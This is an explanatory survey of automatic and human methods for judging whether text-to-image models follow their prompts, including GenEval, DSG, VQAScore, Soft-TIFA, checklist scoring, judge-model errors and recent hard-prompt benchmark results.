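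A picture passes only if everything the program checks is right. GenEval generates four pictures for each prompt, calculates the share that pass in each category, and averages the six shares, so every category counts equally no matter how many prompts it has.

This procedure gives a reason for every failure, such as a missing dog or a wrong colour. Its weaknesses come mostly from the detector and the fixed rules. Holes in an object can cause errors in the colour check, and the detector may put overlapping objects of one kind in a single box. The detector was trained on photographs, so it is less reliable on clip art. Kamath and colleagues add that a correct picture of a suitcase under a table would probably fail because the two boxes overlap too much.

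Outside its counting category, GenEval doesn't penalize extra objects. For the prompt "a photo of a book and a laptop", a picture with three books and two laptops passes. GenEval treats "a book" as "at least one book", which is more lenient than many readers would be.

GenEval could not fully score the bicycles and cows example. Its detector can recognize both objects, but it has no check for "plastic" or "in front of", and each of its counting prompts contains only one kind of object.

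T2I-CompBench, also from 2023, covers a wider range of attributes and relations. It has 6,000 prompts, according to *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It scores different tasks with different models, including object detectors and models that match images with text. It scores colour, texture and shape with BLIP-VQA, which Zarei and colleagues also used. A language model wrote some of the prompts, and not all of them describe something visible. Kamath and colleagues quote one that begins "The rich, complex flavors of the aged wine tantalized the palate".

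Newer detectors can search for any object the user names. *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) combines one of these detectors with a language model that suggests related names, so a search for an albatross also covers "seabird" and "large bird". Its counting rule gives each kind of object 1 point for the exact number, 0.5 for a wrong number, and 0 if it is missing. The picture with five bicycles and three cows would get 0.5 and 1, an average of 0.75, as would a picture with fifty bicycles and three cows. This program can't check "in front of" either, because the centres of flat boxes contain no information about depth.

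### Questions with prerequisites

The Davidsonian Scene Graph, or DSG, also uses generated questions and tries to remove the faults of earlier ones. It is named after the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose work on meaning inspired its method of breaking a sentence into the smallest statements that can be true or false. Cho and colleagues require each question to cover one such statement, and the whole set to cover the prompt without repeating or adding anything.

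A language model first lists the statements in a fixed form: (bicycles) for an object, (bicycles, white) for an attribute, and (in front of, bicycles, cows) for a relation. It then turns each statement into a yes-or-no question. Finally, it notes which statements must be true before another makes sense. For example, "Are there cows?" is a prerequisite for "Are the cows plastic?", and the question about "in front of" makes sense only if both the bicycles and the cows are present.

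Prerequisites are necessary because a judge's answers can contradict each other. For the prompt "A car playing soccer", one judge answered that there was no car in the picture and then that the car was playing soccer. If each question were scored independently, the second answer would earn a point. DSG counts a question as "no" if the answer to any question it depends on is "no". With this rule, the best judge's answers matched people's on 74% of questions, compared with 65% without it.

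The rule would be unnecessary with an accurate judge, which would answer "no" to both questions anyway. But if the judge overlooks an object that is in the picture, such as some small cows, the rule also removes the points for their number, material and position.

DSG doesn't solve the problem of vague prompts. People disagree about the answers to some of its questions, such as whether a city is "highly detailed". Even a well-written question helps little if the judge can't answer it. The judges that Cho and colleagues tested were poor at reading text in pictures, and the best one miscounted in about 40% of cases.

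### One question about the whole prompt

Splitting a prompt can also destroy its meaning. Lin and colleagues give the example "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily". From this, DSG produced questions such as "is the someone talking on the phone?", which no longer make clear who is meant. Their own method, VQAScore, puts the entire prompt into one question:

Does this figure show "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows"? Please answer yes or no.

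The score is not the answer but the probability that the judge assigns to the word "Yes":

VQAScore = P("Yes" | picture, question)

A vision-language model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it produces one, so the probability of "Yes" is available without extra computation. This probability is more informative than the answer itself, particularly for a model that tends to say "Yes". LLaVA-1.5, a popular model, answered "Yes" to 80% of a set of DSG questions for which "No" was correct. Such a model may still give "Yes" a higher probability when the picture matches the text than when it doesn't, and the score preserves that difference.

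Lin and colleagues also used their own judge, CLIP-FlanT5, which encodes the picture and the question together, so its representation of the picture can depend on what the question is about. In LLaVA-1.5 and many similar models, the image tokens come before the question and can't be influenced by it.

Winoground is a set of puzzles, each with two pictures and two captions. To solve a puzzle, a method must score the right caption higher for each picture and the right picture higher for each caption. Random guessing solves 16.7% of the puzzles, and CLIPScore solved 7.8%. With LLaVA-1.5 as the underlying model, DSG solved 15.5% and VQAScore solved 29.8%. VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 solved 46.0%, compared with 85.5% for people.

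VQAScore asks about the whole prompt, while DSG splits it. VQAScore also uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Yes-or-no answers often give two pictures the same score, and a puzzle isn't solved if the scores tie. Part of VQAScore's gain could therefore come from the probabilities, so these results don't prove that splitting prompts is a mistake.

VQAScore's main drawback is that it doesn't show what is wrong with a picture. A probability of 0.3 for the picture with five bicycles could be due to the extra bicycle, uncertainty about whether the cows are plastic, or the strangeness of the scene. The score also depends on which model is the judge. One that misses the extra bicycle might give 0.9, while one that detects it might give 0.1.

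### Probabilities for single atoms

Soft-TIFA, which Kamath and colleagues designed for GenEval 2, combines separate questions with probabilities. GenEval 2's prompts come from templates, so templates can also produce the questions, one for each atom. This guarantees that every part of the prompt is checked, whereas a language model writing the questions might miss something. Because it relies on templates, the method doesn't transfer directly to prompts that people write freely.

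For each atom i, the judge gives a probability pᵢ for the expected answer. Kamath and colleagues average these probabilities in two ways:

Arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Geometric mean = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(1/N)

The arithmetic mean estimates atom-level accuracy. The geometric mean is meant to reflect prompt-level accuracy, because one low probability lowers it much more than it lowers the arithmetic mean. With either mean, a model's final score is the ordinary average over all prompts.

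With the same judge, the geometric mean agreed with people's verdicts on GenEval 2 slightly better than VQAScore did. This supports the idea that VQAScore's advantage over DSG came partly from the probabilities, though GenEval 2's prompts are also much easier to split than Winoground's sentences.

### Checklists for long prompts

Prompts from real users can be far longer than those in GenEval 2. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) selects 310 difficult prompts, averaging about 430 words, from a public website where people submit prompts and vote on the resulting pictures. If a judge were asked only whether a picture matched such a prompt, the answer would almost always be "no" because of some detail, so it would do little to distinguish good systems.

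Ban and colleagues instead have Gemini 3 Pro, Google's language model, turn each prompt into about 30 yes-or-no questions with prerequisites. The model also labels each question as being about either faithfulness or aesthetics, and only the first kind counts towards the faithfulness score. The program starts with the questions that have no prerequisites and works through the rest:

- If any prerequisite has the value 0, the question gets 0.
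- Otherwise, it gets 1 if the judge answers "yes" and 0 if the judge answers "no" or "irrelevant".
- The score is the average of these values.

This applies the same rule as DSG to much longer prompts, with chains of up to five levels. The judge can receive all the questions at once, which is more efficient than asking them one by one. The two methods gave the same answer to 93.8% of the questions, and asking everything at once was slightly more accurate. The score can also serve as a reward when training an image model.

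An ordinary checklist deducts one point for a missing main character and one point for a slightly wrong shade of blue on a button, apart from any points lost on questions that depend on them. Liang and colleagues avoid this by weighting the questions. If the number of bicycles had a weight of 2 and the other six atoms a weight of 1 each, the picture with five bicycles would get 6/8, or 0.75.

A picture may satisfy every item on the checklist and still not make sense as a whole. Liang and colleagues therefore trained a vision-language model on expert reviews to give the whole picture a second score, from 1 to 10. The model subtracts points for each fault it describes. They keep the two scores separate because the checklist is better at catching wrong details, while the overall review is better at judging whether the scene fits together.

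### Scoring the bicycles and cows

The table gives invented probabilities for the picture with five white bicycles and three plastic cows. The last two columns are for another picture with the same five bicycles but no cows. In those columns, the judge's answers contradict each other in the way that prerequisites are meant to correct.

| Atom | Prerequisites | Probability of "yes", with cows | Judge's answer, no cows | Answer after applying prerequisites |
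|---|---|---|---|---|
| four | bicycles | 0.20 | no | no |
| white | bicycles | 0.95 | yes | yes |
| bicycles | none | 0.99 | yes | yes |
| in front of | bicycles, cows | 0.80 | yes | no |
| three | cows | 0.90 | no | no |
| plastic | cows | 0.85 | yes | no |
| cows | none | 0.98 | no | no |

A yes-or-no checklist counts every probability above 0.5 as a "yes". For the picture with cows, six of the seven atoms pass, so the score is 6/7, or **0.86**. Every atom counts equally, and the score doesn't depend on how far the judge's probabilities are from 0.5, so it would be the same whether the probability for "four" were 0.45 or 0.01.

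The probabilities add up to 5.67, so their arithmetic mean is 5.67/7, or **0.81**. This score, too, is higher when more atoms are correct, but it also rises when the judge is more certain of them. About 40% of the lost points come from correct atoms, mostly "in front of" and "plastic". Even if the picture showed four bicycles and the judge gave "four" a probability of 0.95, the score would be only 0.92.

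The product of the probabilities is 0.113, and its seventh root, the geometric mean, is **0.73**. This measure favors pictures without a weak point. If the judge were nearly certain that the count was wrong and gave "four" a probability of 0.01, the geometric mean would fall to 0.48, but the arithmetic mean only to 0.78.

The geometric mean is not the probability that the whole picture is right, which would be the product, 0.113, if the atoms were independent. Taking the root makes prompts of different lengths easier to compare, but it also makes a single error count for less in a long prompt. With one atom at 0.1 and the others at 0.9, the geometric mean is 0.43 for three atoms and 0.72 for ten.

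Strict prompt-level scoring gives the picture 0 because one atom is wrong. This suits a user who needs exactly four bicycles, but it gives a near miss the same score as a blank picture. An image model could therefore improve a great deal on long prompts before its score rose.

A plain checklist would give the picture without cows 4/7, or 0.57, because the judge answered "yes" to "white", "bicycles", "in front of" and "plastic". The last two answers make no sense without cows, so applying the prerequisites changes them to "no" and lowers the score to 2/7, or 0.29. If the picture had exactly four bicycles, "four" would also pass and the score would be 3/7, or 0.43.

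Cho and colleagues also tried leaving out questions whose prerequisites had failed. "In front of", "three" and "plastic" would then not be counted, and the picture with five bicycles would get 2 of the remaining 4 atoms, or 0.50. Under this rule, a picture loses one point for a missing object however much the prompt said about it, whereas under the usual rule it loses four for the missing cows.

### Why scores from different methods are not comparable

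A score of 0.8 can be a rescaled similarity in CLIPScore, the share of pictures that pass in GenEval, the share of questions answered correctly in TIFA or a probability in VQAScore. No formula can convert one score into another, because the methods can rank the same two pictures in opposite orders. Suppose a judge gives every atom of another bicycles-and-cows picture a probability of 0.75. Its arithmetic mean is 0.75, which is lower than the 0.81 of the picture with five bicycles. Its geometric mean is also 0.75, which is higher than the five-bicycle picture's 0.73, and it gets full marks under both checklist and strict scoring.

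Scores with the same name may be on different scales. Hessel and colleagues would report a cosine of 0.32 as a CLIPScore of 0.80, while Ghosh and colleagues, who multiply by 100, would report it as 32. Peng and Ma's figures for guidance strength are plain cosines. There are also several versions of CLIP, each with its own embeddings. The wording of VQAScore's question also varies. For example, Kamath and colleagues ask for an answer "in one word".

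A system's score depends at least as much on the prompts as on the scoring method. Ban and colleagues scored the same systems on three benchmarks with the same judge and similar yes-or-no questions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image got 0.97 on DPG-Bench, 0.95 on the DSG prompts and 0.86 on Arena-T2I Hard. Ideogram 3 got 0.89, 0.86 and 0.52 on the same benchmarks.

Changing only the model that writes the questions can shift the results. When Ban and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.4 as the question writer and kept the same prompts and judge, every system's score fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but no system moved more than one place in the ranking. When Pramanik and colleagues replaced the models that read the prompts and judge the attributes in SANEval, scores changed by about 0.05 on average and by up to 0.105 for spatial relations, and some systems with similar scores swapped places.

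## How far can automatic scores be trusted?

An automatic score can be trusted only as far as it agrees with people who look at the same pictures. But human judgement also varies with what raters are asked and how researchers combine their answers.

### Ways of asking people

The simplest method is to ask people a yes-or-no question. To audit GenEval, Kamath and colleagues asked three people whether each picture matched its prompt and took the majority answer. All three agreed on 85.1% of the pictures. For GenEval 2, whose prompts have up to ten atoms, raters judged each atom separately. This also shows which parts of the prompt a picture got wrong. Only one person rated each picture, because three raters had agreed completely on 91% of the 200 cases in a pilot study.

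A graded scale, usually from 1 to 5, lets raters distinguish a near miss from a complete failure, although two people may mean different things by a 4. Pairwise voting avoids the scale. The voter sees two pictures made from the same prompt and picks the better one. Public leaderboards turn such votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system i a strength sᵢ:

P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

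A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The model can then compare two systems that voters never saw side by side. If A beats B in 75% of votes (odds of 3 to 1) and B beats C equally often, the model predicts that A will beat C in 90% of votes (odds of 9 to 1). Leaderboards usually rescale the strengths so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. On that scale, a system with a 135-point lead should win slightly more than two thirds of the votes.

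A high rank on a leaderboard based on people's votes doesn't guarantee prompt adherence, because voters may choose a picture for its looks. On the leaderboard that supplied the prompts for Arena-T2I Hard, Recraft V4 was 29th, yet it came fourth of the 11 systems that Ban and colleagues scored for faithfulness. Hunyuan Image 3.0 ranked higher with voters, at 15th, but came tenth for faithfulness. Across all 11 systems, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.64, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ban and colleagues conclude that voters sometimes put aesthetics first. The prompts may also explain part of the difference, since people vote on prompts of every kind and the faithfulness test uses only long, difficult ones.

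### How the question changes the result

For *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people rate the same pictures in four ways. Raters gave an overall grade, checked the picture against the prompt word by word, answered the yes-or-no questions of the Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), or chose between two pictures side by side. The table gives average scores from the first three methods, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, for about 1,000 prompts from existing collections.

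| Model | Word by word | Overall grade | DSG questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Muse | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| SDXL | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a close second and Imagen is last by two of the methods, but by the third Imagen is second and Stable Diffusion 1.5 is clearly last. A researcher who had used only one method would have reported either Imagen or Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the weakest model, depending on the method.

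Part of the difference comes from faulty questions. For one prompt that excluded cars, the four pictures got full or nearly full marks from raters who judged the words or gave an overall grade, but only 0.50 to 0.67 on the DSG questions. The automatically generated questions included whether there were cars, so raters who correctly answered "no" lowered the score.

Wiles and colleagues measured agreement among raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On these prompts, alpha ranged from 0.66 to 0.82 for single words, 0.57 to 0.72 for DSG questions and 0.36 to 0.78 for overall grades. It was lower for side-by-side choices, averaging 0.45, perhaps because raters who find both pictures acceptable must choose by taste.

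Even human rating methods don't consistently agree on single pictures. On a subset of prompts where raters mostly agreed, the grades and checklists predicted the side-by-side choice only about 70% of the time. It is therefore unreasonable to expect an automatic score to match every kind of human rating closely.

### AUROC

AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is a common measure of how well a score separates the pictures that people accept from those they reject. It is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted picture has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

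Suppose two accepted pictures score 0.9 and 0.6, and two rejected ones score 0.7 and 0.3. Pairing each accepted picture with each rejected one gives four pairs. The accepted picture scores higher in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so AUROC is 75%.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, so a method with a high AUROC can still be misleading about how often a model succeeds. Soft-TIFA's geometric mean had an AUROC of 94.5% on GenEval 2, but it gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image a score of 44.6 out of 100, while people judged only 31.0% of that model's pictures fully correct.

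### The GenEval audit

When GenEval appeared in 2023, its verdicts matched those of human raters on 83% of images, and on 91% when the raters were unanimous. Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with eight models released over three years. All eight generated images from the 553 prompts, and six also generated images from versions that a language model had expanded. Three raters judged each image, giving 23,226 annotations in total.

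The table shows the results for the original prompts. The last column is a rough estimate, explained below, and does not come from the audit.

| Model | GenEval score | Human score | Gap | GenEval score expected if 17% of verdicts are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 | 45 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 | 54 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 67 |
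| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 | 68 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 | 65 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 | 75 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 | 78 |

GenEval's scores were within about three points of human judgments for the two oldest models but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. Kamath and colleagues call this growing disagreement benchmark drift. It also affects how models rank, since GenEval scores Qwen-Image six points above Gemini, while people rate Gemini slightly higher. Papers often report improvements of two or three points on GenEval, which are much smaller than these errors.

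One cause is the detector, which was trained on COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above, surrounded by chairs or people. It recognised a dining table drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labelled one drawn by Bagel as a bench. GenEval's colour check relies on CLIP, which is also old. The fixed rules about boxes also reject some correct pictures, such as the one of the suitcase under a table.

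Part of the gap could have appeared even if the detector had worked equally well on old and new pictures. A judge can wrongly reject only correct pictures and wrongly accept only incorrect ones. Suppose GenEval is wrong about 17% of each kind, which would fit its 83% agreement at release. If a model's true accuracy is a, its expected score is:

0.83 · a + 0.17 · (1 − a)

Stable Diffusion 2.1 has an accuracy of 42.5%, at which the two kinds of error nearly cancel out and the expected score is 45%. Gemini's accuracy is 93.1%, which leaves few incorrect pictures for GenEval to accept by mistake, so wrong rejections outnumber wrong acceptances and the expected score is 78%. This estimate is within four points of the actual GenEval score for all eight models. The calculation assumes equal error rates, but it suggests that better image models alone could account for much of the drift.

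The calculation can't explain why GenEval's error was 11.0 points for Qwen-Image but 17.7 for Gemini, since people found the two almost equally accurate. Something about Gemini's images must have caused more wrong rejections.

A later check supports the view that GenEval now mainly errs by rejecting good pictures. *EPIC* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the 227 pictures from its own system that GenEval had marked wrong, and GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them. But these were another model's judgments, and the check left out the pictures that GenEval had passed, so it couldn't find bad pictures that GenEval had accepted.

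GenEval also has little room left to distinguish good models. When the prompts were expanded, people accepted at least 94.8% of the pictures from each of FLUX.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

### One question or several

Drift continues even when a vision-language model replaces the old detector. Kamath and colleagues tested this on GenEval 2, using as judges three generations of Alibaba's Qwen-VL models, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. They compared VQAScore, which asks one question about the whole prompt, with Soft-TIFA, which asks a separate question about each atom.

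With VQAScore, each judge agreed well with people on image models released before it, but less well on later ones. The decline was smaller with Soft-TIFA. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a question about one atom is less sensitive to changes in picture style. A judge can answer "How many cows are there?" just by recognising and counting cows. Deciding whether a picture shows "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" requires it to combine seven conditions in a single probability, and an unfamiliar style could disturb any of them.

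That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. All eight image models were older than the newest judge, so it was too early to tell whether that judge's agreement with people would decline. Kamath and colleagues caution that Soft-TIFA may also drift over a longer period.

With the newest judge, Soft-TIFA's geometric mean had an AUROC of 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. Most of its lead over VQAScore came from pictures made from expanded prompts (94.4% versus 90.5%) rather than from the original prompts (94.2% versus 93.5%).

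Soft-TIFA's advantage over VQAScore doesn't carry over to all prompts. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on three other sets of human ratings, using Qwen3.5-27B as the judge throughout. VQAScore's rank correlation with human ratings was higher on GenAI-Bench (0.70 against 0.55) and slightly higher on RichHF (0.66 against 0.64), while Soft-TIFA's was higher on TIFA160 (0.76 against 0.74). These results don't contradict the one on GenEval 2, because this version of Soft-TIFA used the arithmetic mean and questions written by a language model, whereas GenEval 2 uses templates that guarantee a question for every atom.

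Scoring with separate questions failed badly on negation. In one of the tests by Ramos and colleagues, a method had to choose the right caption for a photograph from four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. VQAScore was right 84.7% of the time and Soft-TIFA only 19.1%. Soft-TIFA counts "yes" as the correct answer to every question, but for negated captions the correct answer to 87% of the questions was "no". If the caption describes a street with no cars and the question is "Are there cars?", a picture that correctly shows no cars loses points.

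Their own method, DEPICT, asks the judge each question twice, once with the picture and once with only the caption. It gives credit when the answers agree:

agreement = p(yes | picture) · p(yes | caption) + p(no | picture) · p(no | caption)

Scoring the same questions this way raised accuracy on the negation test from 19.1% to 88.3%. The full method also averages in a VQAScore for the whole caption. Among the methods that used the same judge, it correlated best with human judgments on all three sets of ratings, though its lead was clear only on GenAI-Bench. On TIFA160, an evaluator that other researchers trained for the task did slightly better (0.80 against 0.78). Because DEPICT uses the same model for both answers, that model may make the same mistake twice, which would count as agreement.

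Good agreement on the benchmark a scoring method was designed for is weak evidence that the method will do well on other prompts. *DynEval* (2026) tested GenEval 2's scorer on several benchmarks and found agreement of about 0.71 on GenEval 2 itself, but between 0.39 and 0.60 on three others.

### SANEval's weak correlation

To validate SANEval, Pramanik and colleagues had four people grade 500 pictures from 1 to 5, 100 each for positions, counts, colours, shapes and textures. The raters agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.848).

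SANEval's correlation with the graders' average grades was 0.222 when the researchers rounded each average to a whole number, but only 0.104 when they didn't. Rounding discards information, so a robust result should hardly depend on it. With 500 pictures, unrelated scores would often have a correlation of up to about 0.09 in either direction, so the unrounded figure is barely distinguishable from no relation. The rank correlation was lower still, at 0.075.

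The older methods did worse on the same pictures. With rounded averages, the correlation was −0.030 for GenEval and −0.016 for T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of T2I-CompBench. On counting prompts, both correlations were clearly negative (−0.220 and −0.249), so pictures that people graded higher tended to get lower scores. The researchers had left out objects that the older detectors can't recognize, so missing vocabulary can't explain the poor results.

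SANEval's low correlation is surprising because its detector seems accurate. Annotators checked 24,012 of the boxes it drew and found 96.6% of them valid. But that check didn't cover objects the detector had missed. If it overlooks a bicycle, the count is wrong even when all the boxes it drew are valid. SANEval also gives half a mark for any wrong number, however far off, which may lower the correlation further.

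### Mistakes by judge models

The judge for Arena-T2I Hard did much better in its own test. Ban and colleagues had a person answer 1,810 questions about 100 pictures and used these answers to check several judges. Gemini 3 Flash was right 93.0% of the time and Qwen3.5-27B 91.9%. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the correct answer to 70% of the questions was "yes", so a judge that always answered "yes" would have scored 70%.

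A weaker judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, was only about five points less accurate than Gemini 3 Flash, but it erred mainly by being too lenient. It accepted 99% of the details that were right and about half of those that were wrong. Such leniency makes systems look more alike. If one system gets 50% of details right and another gets 90%, this judge would score them at about 75% and 94%, a gap of 19 points instead of 40, assuming it makes the same kinds of error on both.

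Hayes and colleagues report a similar weakness in VQAScore, whose values are high in general, even for tasks at which image models usually fail.

All 100 pictures in the Arena test came from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which is much weaker than the systems the benchmark ranks. GenEval also looked accurate on the models of its time, so the 93.0% may not hold for pictures from newer models, whose mistakes are probably subtler.

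Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tested how well judges spot subtle mistakes. They generated pictures for 750 prompts with Gemini 3 Pro Image, then had the same model edit an error into each, such as a wrong colour, a misplaced object or a misspelled sign. People checked that the errors were real. The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B.

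| Method | Planted errors that made no difference to the verdict |
|---|---|
| One overall grade per picture | 46% to 55% |
| Separate grades for several aspects | 33% to 47% |
| Choice between the original and the edited picture, by aspect | 18% to 26% |

When the judges gave one overall grade, about half of the planted errors did not change it. This is consistent with the 93.0% accuracy in the Arena test, because that judge answered a direct question about every detail, whereas these judges had to notice the errors unprompted. Some of the errors also had little to do with the prompt. The hardest to detect were physical impossibilities, such as shadows that point towards the light.

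Side-by-side comparison caught more errors, but it also produced false differences. Khan and colleagues made some edits that left the picture equally faithful to the prompt, so the right verdict was a tie. When the judges compared pictures by aspect, they called a tie in only 11% to 19% of these cases. Part of their success with real errors may therefore come from a tendency to pick a winner, perhaps because editing leaves visible traces.

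Giving the judges more time to reason didn't reliably help. Some judges also mentioned an error in their explanation without lowering the grade, so their bad grades didn't always come from failing to detect errors.

Judge models are still better at assessing adherence than at finding visual flaws. In *ImagenWorld*, a judge model's ratings matched people's most closely on whether a picture was relevant to its prompt, but they were too lenient about defects such as unreadable text.

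### Comparisons that a score can support

Averages over many prompts are much more reliable than scores for single pictures, because errors unrelated to the system under test partly cancel out. When Ban and colleagues changed the question writer, every system's average fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but the ranking hardly changed. The correlation between the systems' old and new averages was 0.99, while the correlation between their old and new scores on a single prompt averaged 0.67.

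Wiles and colleagues found the same contrast. On single pairs of pictures, VQAScore with Google's Gemini Flash as the judge matched people's choice 73% to 77% of the time. But when whole models were compared over many prompts, CLIP was the only method whose scores ever showed one model winning when people's ratings significantly favored the other. The methods did sometimes miss a difference that people had found, or show one that people had not.

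A judge model can also correctly rank two closely related systems. Ban and colleagues collected 1,899 human votes on pictures from seven versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In each of six match-ups, people and Gemini 3 Flash preferred the same version.

Small differences are unreliable even with a perfect judge, because another set of prompts would give slightly different results. If a system gets a share p of n prompts right, the standard error of that share is:

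√(p · (1 − p) / n)

A rate of 35% measured on 800 prompts has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so its 95% margin of error is about 3.3 points either way. For the difference between two such systems, the margin is about 4.7 points if their failures are independent, and smaller if they tend to fail on the same prompts.

Using more prompts reduces this random error but not a judge's bias against one system's style. GenEval's six-point lead for Qwen-Image over Gemini came from a bias of this kind. A lead of a few points can be good evidence when researchers compare two versions of one model, since the pictures probably look alike and the judge's errors affect both about equally. Between systems from different developers or years, the same lead is weak evidence unless people have also checked a sample of pictures from each.

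Absolute scores are the least trustworthy figures. A score of 0.85 on Arena-T2I Hard is evidence that a system did better than one that scored 0.52 with the same prompts, questions and judge. It doesn't establish that the system satisfies 85% of what users ask for, because changing only the question writer can move the score by several points.

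## How often do current systems get everything in a prompt right?

The answer depends mostly on the prompt. In a 2025 study by Kamath and colleagues, people judged pictures made from GenEval's short prompts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image with expanded prompts scored highest, at 96.7%. On prompts that researchers wrote in 2026 to be as hard as possible, the best image model met every requirement only 23.9% of the time. Both sets of prompts are extreme, so neither figure is a success rate for everyday use.

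The results below predate the newest systems. OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026, and Google Pics, Google's tool for making and editing images, began switching to Nano Banana 2.1 on 16 November, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*. Both companies promise more precise editing, which is different from following a first prompt. The latest OpenAI model with results here is GPT-Image-2.5, which powers the version of ChatGPT's image tool that OpenAI announced on 8 September in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Google's models also have nicknames: Gemini 2.5 Flash Image is Nano Banana, Gemini 3 Pro Image is Nano Banana Pro, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image is Nano Banana 2.

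### Deliberately hard prompts

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) presents a benchmark of 801 prompts, written with the help of AI and published in October 2026. Each prompt contains at least one requirement that is very hard for image models to meet. One describes a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun. Another describes 23 dice that add up to 131, which is 7 below the maximum, so at least 16 of them must show a six.

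A picture must first pass some easy questions, such as whether it contains many dice, and scores zero if it fails any. There are then 2.2 hard questions on average. The strict score is the share of pictures that pass every question, so it is a form of prompt-level accuracy, while the relaxed score gives partial credit. For most prompts, the judge model marks the evidence on the picture, for example by drawing a box around each die, and an ordinary program counts the marks.

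| System | All requirements met | Score with partial credit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9% | 40.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro (ByteDance) | 15.1% | 28.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9% | 29.6 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 12.4% | 25.4 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2% | 23.4 |
| FLUX.2 pro | 6.3% | 15.0 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 6.0% | 15.8 |
| Nano Banana | 5.5% | 15.3 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.2% | 14.9 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 3.5% | 10.3 |
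| Qwen-Image | 2.2% | 5.7 |

With about 800 prompts, the margin of error for Nano Banana Pro is about three points either way, so its lead is not due to sampling chance. Seedream 5.0 Pro and GPT-Image-2.5 are effectively tied. The lowest scores may be too high, because the program drops a picture if the judge can't mark the evidence, and it dropped more pictures from weaker systems. This can happen when lettering is unreadable or an object isn't recognisable.

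OpenAI's models have improved with every release, from 5.2% for GPT-Image-1 to 14.9% for GPT-Image-2.5. Google's newer Nano Banana 2 does only about half as well as Nano Banana Pro, but it belongs to the company's lighter Flash line. Among open models, newer releases were not consistently better.

#### What the systems can and can't do

The next table gives the strict score for each kind of requirement. GPT-6 Astra is a language model from OpenAI, not an image model, so Hu and colleagues had it write a web page whose code draws the picture.

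| Requirement | Example | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-6 Astra (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text under constraints | Twelve rhyming lines, each ending in "-ation" | 41.5% | 30.4% | 65.4% |
| Results the prompt doesn't state | 23 dice that add up to 131 | 38.1% | 6.5% | 58.4% |
| Scenes against common sense | A team celebrating its own defeat | 27.8% | 23.0% | 38.4% |
| Symbols | The structural formula of a molecule | 25.6% | 20.5% | 45.5% |
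| Consistency across the picture | A comic character whose hat and rings stay the same | 24.4% | 9.8% | 30.0% |
| Quantities and precision | An exact angle or a large number of objects | 17.1% | 13.2% | 40.8% |
| Physics | Water jets from different heights landing in different places | 13.1% | 8.1% | 25.6% |
| Space and perspective | A drawing in three-point perspective | 11.2% | 18.4% | 26.7% |
| World knowledge | The right time difference between two countries | 10.5% | 6.8% | 27.5% |

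Each row is based on roughly 90 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. The gap in the second row is far too large to be chance. T2I-CoReBench, an ICLR 2026 benchmark of 38 models, found that content a prompt only implies is harder for image models than content it states. GPT-Image-2.5 clearly fits this pattern, since it does worse on unstated results than on any other kind of requirement, but Nano Banana Pro does better on them than on almost anything else. GPT-Image-2.5 seems to have more trouble working out the answer than drawing it, because its score in this row rose to 55.8% when a language model rewrote the prompts first.

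GPT-6 Astra met every requirement in 40.5% of its pictures, well ahead of every image model. Code has an advantage with quantities because a program can draw exactly 35 objects by repeating one instruction 35 times, while a diffusion model has no counter. The comparison is less fair for world knowledge because GPT-6 Astra had internet access. Its pictures were also plainer, and a judge model scored them 4.61 out of 10 for aesthetics, compared with 5.08 for Nano Banana Pro and 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

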